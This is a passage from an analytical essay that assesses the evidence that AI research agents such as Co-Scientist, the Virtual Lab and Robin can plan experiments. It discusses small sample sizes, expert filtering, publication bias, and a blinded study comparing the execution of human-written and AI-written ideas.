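Twenty problems would still leave a lot of doubt. If half of the plans on each side succeed, and the two results for a problem are unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates extends about 31 percentage points either way. To show that the agents' success rate is no more than 10 points lower, with the error rates used before, the organisers would need:

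n = 2.80² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.10² = 392 problems

Few funders would pay for that. A graded outcome, such as blind reviewers' scores for the finished projects, gives more information per project than a record of success or failure, so the test would need fewer projects.

### When people choose what to test

Gottweis and colleagues' leukaemia project shows why the draw matters. They gave oncologists the 30 drug proposals that Co-Scientist had ranked highest. The oncologists chose five to test in the laboratory, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells.

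Three of the five drugs tested worked, but the success rate of all 30 of Co-Scientist's proposals is unknown, because nobody knows what the other 25 drugs would have done. The rate could be anywhere from 10% (3 in 30), if all of those would have failed, to 93% (28 in 30), if all would have worked. Suppose that six of the 30 would have worked. Five drugs chosen at random would include one of those six on average, while oncologists with good judgement might well pick three.

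For a laboratory that wants help, this hardly matters, because its own experts will also choose from the list. But the result can't show that the agents could have done without the experts. To test that, the laboratory would have to try the system's own top five. It could also mix Co-Scientist's proposals with proposals from other oncologists, and have the experts choose without knowing who or what had written each one.

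Results are filtered again after the experiment, when somebody decides whether to publish them. Google paid for the liver experiments described below and for Raman's experiment on muscle and nerve cells, which was still under way when Jones wrote in 2025. If experiments like these fail and nobody reports them, the published success rate rises. A public register of every proposal that enters a laboratory would prevent this.

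The main counts that the builders have reported are small:

| Test | Proposals available | Tested | Promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis targets | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Virtual Lab, nanobody designs | 92 | 92 | 2 |

The figure of 15 liver proposals comes from *AI co-scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*.

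### Leukaemia drugs

The three successful drugs from the first list were binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib was the most potent. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar halved the cells' survival, while the same effect in non-leukaemia control cells took a much higher concentration. An earlier clinical trial had already tested binimetinib in patients with relapsed leukaemia and found little benefit. Co-Scientist proposed using it instead as part of the first treatment a patient receives, but a test on cells in a dish cannot assess that use.

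Gottweis and colleagues then set the system a harder task. They asked it for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback and no outside data on which genes the cancer cells depend on. Experts picked three drugs from its list, and one, KIRA6, worked. KIRA6 is the compound in the eight-concentration plan described at the start.

Even KIRA6's success was partial. It halved the survival of one leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, while the control cells needed 180. The other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less effective against two of the four lines than against the control cells. By the example criterion above, KIRA6 would pass on one line out of four, and only a rule written beforehand could determine whether that counts as success.

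The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In one cell line, most of them worked better than expected from the effects of each drug alone. In another, KG-1a, some did, but in others the drugs interfered with each other. Testing randomly chosen combinations of similar cancer drugs alongside these seven would show how often combinations work better than expected by chance.

In all, four of the eight single drugs showed promise (95% interval about 16% to 84%). Gottweis and colleagues describe these experiments as a first biological check and not a substitute for preclinical and clinical testing, which seems right. The results still show that the system's proposals were specific enough for a laboratory to act on, and that some passed the first test.

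### Two liver targets against none

The liver experiment is unusual because it put a human expert's choices through the same test as the AI's. Gary Peltz, a medical researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, report that Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control how cells read their DNA. Peltz, a co-author, picked two other targets from the literature. The laboratory tested drugs against all five in organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human cells.

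Co-Scientist chose three targets and Peltz chose two. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug for its third target failed and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked. Accounts of the study often describe this as three drugs against two, but the laboratory used five compounds for Co-Scientist's three targets, including three that block the same protein.

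An exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a result this favourable to Co-Scientist. If two of the five targets work and luck decides which, the probability that both are among Co-Scientist's three is:

p = (3/5) × (2/4) = 0.3

A system with no better judgement than Peltz's would do this well in three cases out of ten. Even a perfect score, three of three against none of two, would have given p = 0.1, so no result with these five targets could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting compounds instead of targets gives four of five against none of two, and p = 1/7, or about 0.14. That overstates the evidence, because three drugs that block the same protein are not three independent successes.

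The comparison was also an imperfect contest, because Peltz was one scientist rather than a team, and his two targets were additions to Co-Scientist's three, so he could not get credit for a target the system had already named. Peltz also did part of the system's planning. He told PsyPost, for its article *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that he had carefully prepared the single prompt, which specified the area (epigenomic effects, the control of gene activity without changes to the DNA sequence) and the use of organoids. Within those limits, Co-Scientist contributed to the experimental plan by recommending measuring gene activity in single cells and mapping which stretches of DNA were accessible, and the laboratory did both.

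Other liver researchers told Jones that the suggestions were neither innovative nor profound. Shuang Wang of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai called them "pretty common sense, not much insight really". Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist at Google, replied that things can look obvious in hindsight. Peltz found only two papers on the most promising drug, vorinostat, as a treatment for liver fibrosis, and many more on his own choices. But the idea had already been published, if not widely noticed, since Guan and colleagues themselves cite earlier experiments in which vorinostat made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents.

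Organisers could settle such arguments by asking several specialists, before the experiment, which targets they would try and how likely each is to work. If most name vorinostat's target, it was an obvious choice.

If the drug candidates were obvious, that weakens the claim that AI agents made a discovery more than the claim that they can replace experts. A laboratory that hires an expert to plan a drug screen mostly wants sensible candidates, and would be content with "common sense" if the drugs worked. The sample size of five targets is a bigger problem for the claim that agents can replace experts.

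### The gene-transfer case

Co-Scientist's most famous success involved no new experiment. Mobile pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between bacteria. They build a protein shell to travel in, but not the tail that the shell needs to inject its DNA into a new cell. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs turn up in so many species. They found that the shells leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from various phages (viruses that infect bacteria), including tails released by other bacterial species.

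Before publishing this, they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with theirs ranked first. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Costa told the BBC the main hypothesis was "a mirror of the experimental results".

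On the favourable reading, the system made a real scientific inference. As thinkmicrobe points out in *Ay ay ay AI*, the manuscript the team had submitted was not public. Jones adds that the idea went against established thought at the time. The other four hypotheses also had some value. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

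On the sceptical reading, the researchers had given Co-Scientist most of the answer. Their background material included their own 2023 paper, which described how these elements take phage tails. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, explains that the team believed at the time that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, so Co-Scientist only had to drop that restriction. Penadés told Jones that the system "made an obvious correlation" from the material it was given, though he thinks the result should still count as a new hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues write in the main Co-Scientist paper that the system had "only minimal background information", which is hard to reconcile with the detailed question and the 2023 paper it received.

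The two readings are compatible. The inference was short, but the researchers behind the 2023 paper had not made it straight away, perhaps because they took the restriction for granted. A system that doesn't share a field's assumptions could be useful for that reason. To find out how much of the answer the paper gave away, someone could ask the system the same question without the paper, and give the full file to microbiologists from outside the field.

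Google DeepMind suggests the insight would have saved the team years. It might have saved some of that time, but much of the work in such a project is showing that a hypothesis is true. A laboratory given five plausible explanations would still have had to test them, without knowing that the first was right. People had also planned and run the experiments that confirmed it. The case is therefore evidence about proposing a hypothesis, from one question whose askers already knew the answer. It provides little evidence about planning the work that follows.

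### Ninety-two nanobodies from one plan

The Virtual Lab's success rate is clearer because the laboratory tested all 92 designs. Two stood out because, according to the abstract of *The Virtual Lab*, they bound better to the recent JN.1 or KP.3 variants of the COVID-19 virus and still bound strongly to the original spike protein. Kim and colleagues identify them as altered versions of two known nanobodies, each with four mutations. One gained binding to both variants, and the other to JN.1 only.

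Two out of 92 designs is 2.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 7.6%. Some of the other 90 may still be useful, since the abstract reports a range of functional nanobodies. Laboratories doing this kind of work make many variants because they expect few to succeed, so a low rate isn't a bad result.

As a test of the agents' planning, however, the 92 designs are a sample of one, because they all came from one plan, the sequence of software that the agents had chosen. That plan worked, but another agent team, or the same one on another day, might have chosen a sequence that produced ten good nanobodies or none.

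The reviewers on PREreview point out that the test also had no comparison with ChatGPT alone or with a conventional design method on the same task. The agents would have matched an expert on this problem if a bioinformatician's usual method also produced two good binders from 92 attempts, but their plan would have added nothing if random mutations of the same four nanobodies produced as many. The reviewers also ask for tests of whether the nanobodies neutralise the virus, since a molecule can stick to the spike protein without stopping an infection.

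### Robin and the argument about novelty

Unlike the other two systems, FutureHouse's Robin also interprets the results. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), it proposes experiments, analyses the data and generates updated hypotheses. People still do the laboratory work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) presents this as one continuous workflow, which makes Robin relevant to whether agents can revise a plan after the first result.

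Robin's main project was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed targeting a process in retinal cells and treating the disease with ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested a follow-up study of how the treatment works, which pointed to further possible drug targets. Nature Asia's press release describes these successes but gives no count of the drugs that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

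The FutureHouse team said that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for this disease, and that people would have struggled to reach the idea without the agents. Critics on Twitter called it obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, team member White took this as a compliment: "It means that people believe it and it's possible." The team also conceded that the idea was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

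Both sides are partly right. An earlier cell study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, tested ripasudil on the type of retinal cell involved, and its introduction links inflammation of those cells to macular degeneration. A review of retinal diseases, *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress in the pathogenesis and therapy*, also discusses ripasudil, but for glaucoma. Someone who had read the cell study could have gone on to propose the drug for macular degeneration. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that".

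Such hypotheses make convenient tests because a laboratory can check them quickly, but they need less planning than most research. Choosing a drug for an established test on cells is a much smaller task than designing a two-year study, so success at the first is weak evidence of ability to do the second.

Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Newer models have long since surpassed these and the models behind the Virtual Lab and Co-Scientist, but the comparisons would still be missing even with better models.

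### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

One study does have random assignment, blind review and a human comparison. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out ideas from their 2024 study, in which reviewers had rated a single agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts.

The 43 researchers who finished had published about 15 papers on average. Each named preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from the agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing.

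The people carrying out the ideas could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change. The human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and the AI ideas 3.1. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know the source of the ideas either, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Si and colleagues had registered the design and hypotheses in advance.

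The average scores, from 1 to 10, before and after the work were:

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept their scores on everything except the overall rating. The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, and their lead disappeared. Comparing the two falls removes the effect of reviewers simply being stricter with finished papers than with ideas. For the overall score:

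extra fall = (5.38 − 3.41) − (4.60 − 3.97) ≈ 1.35 points

The extra fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant on all four measures. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on every measure. Most of these differences were significant when Si and colleagues counted each review separately, but none were when they counted each idea once, which is the safer analysis. On this evidence, the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study was too small to show that they were worse.

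The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the work was done, they often assumed that the method would succeed. One called an AI idea exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak measurements that few had mentioned before.

The AI ideas were also less realistic about resources. Six of the 24 called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced them with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. One AI idea had impressed reviewers because it proposed using native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking them. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main result.

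Another likely cause is that the agent submitted only its own top-ranked ideas. Ranking ideas by their text alone will favour some that look better than they are. Co-Scientist's tournament carries the same risk.

The study was limited to a single agent on an old model and to ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Each project also depended on the skill of the one person who carried it out. Those who worked on human ideas spent 19 hours longer on average, though they were slightly less familiar with their topics, and reviewers rated the quality of the code equally. Si and colleagues also excluded one project because the idea was too vague to carry out, which would have been a failure under the rule that every plan counts.

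Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which ran on the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, also started with sensible proposals and finished with poor papers. This doesn't replicate Si and colleagues' study, because the agents carried out their own proposals, and a bad result could have come from the plan or from the work. A replication would have human researchers carry out a current agent team's plans.

### What a score on paper can predict

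Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before it was carried out was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, the two excitement scores had a moderately negative correlation, so a funder who chose the ideas first rated most exciting would have done slightly worse than one who chose at random.

Random errors in paper scores make a trial less precise, but an error that favours one side is more dangerous. The extra fall of 1.35 points is 15% of the range from 1 to 10, or 0.6 points on the invented trial's scale from 1 to 5, which is twice that trial's margin of 0.3. If reviewers overrated the agents' plans by that much, an agent team that tied with the experts on paper would really be 0.6 points worse, and would probably still pass.

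That 0.6 can't be assumed to hold for other models and other fields, but the organisers can measure the figure for their own trial by carrying out plans for a random subset of the problems and comparing how far each side's scores fall. They can also ask reviewers of the written plans to forecast how likely the main experiment is to give a clear answer within the budget, instead of giving a general impression. Once the projects are finished, the organisers can check whose forecasts were accurate.

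Automated laboratories could make carrying out the plans cheaper. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5, a single model, designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them. A robot carries out a plan the same way whoever wrote it, and it can run a whole batch without anyone picking the plans they prefer. But Google DeepMind notes that such laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells take time to grow however fast the robots are.

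Google DeepMind also gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its ideas in the laboratory. The company could turn that programme into a fair test at little extra cost by adding proposals from human experts without labelling them, choosing at random which proposals the scientists try, and publishing every result.
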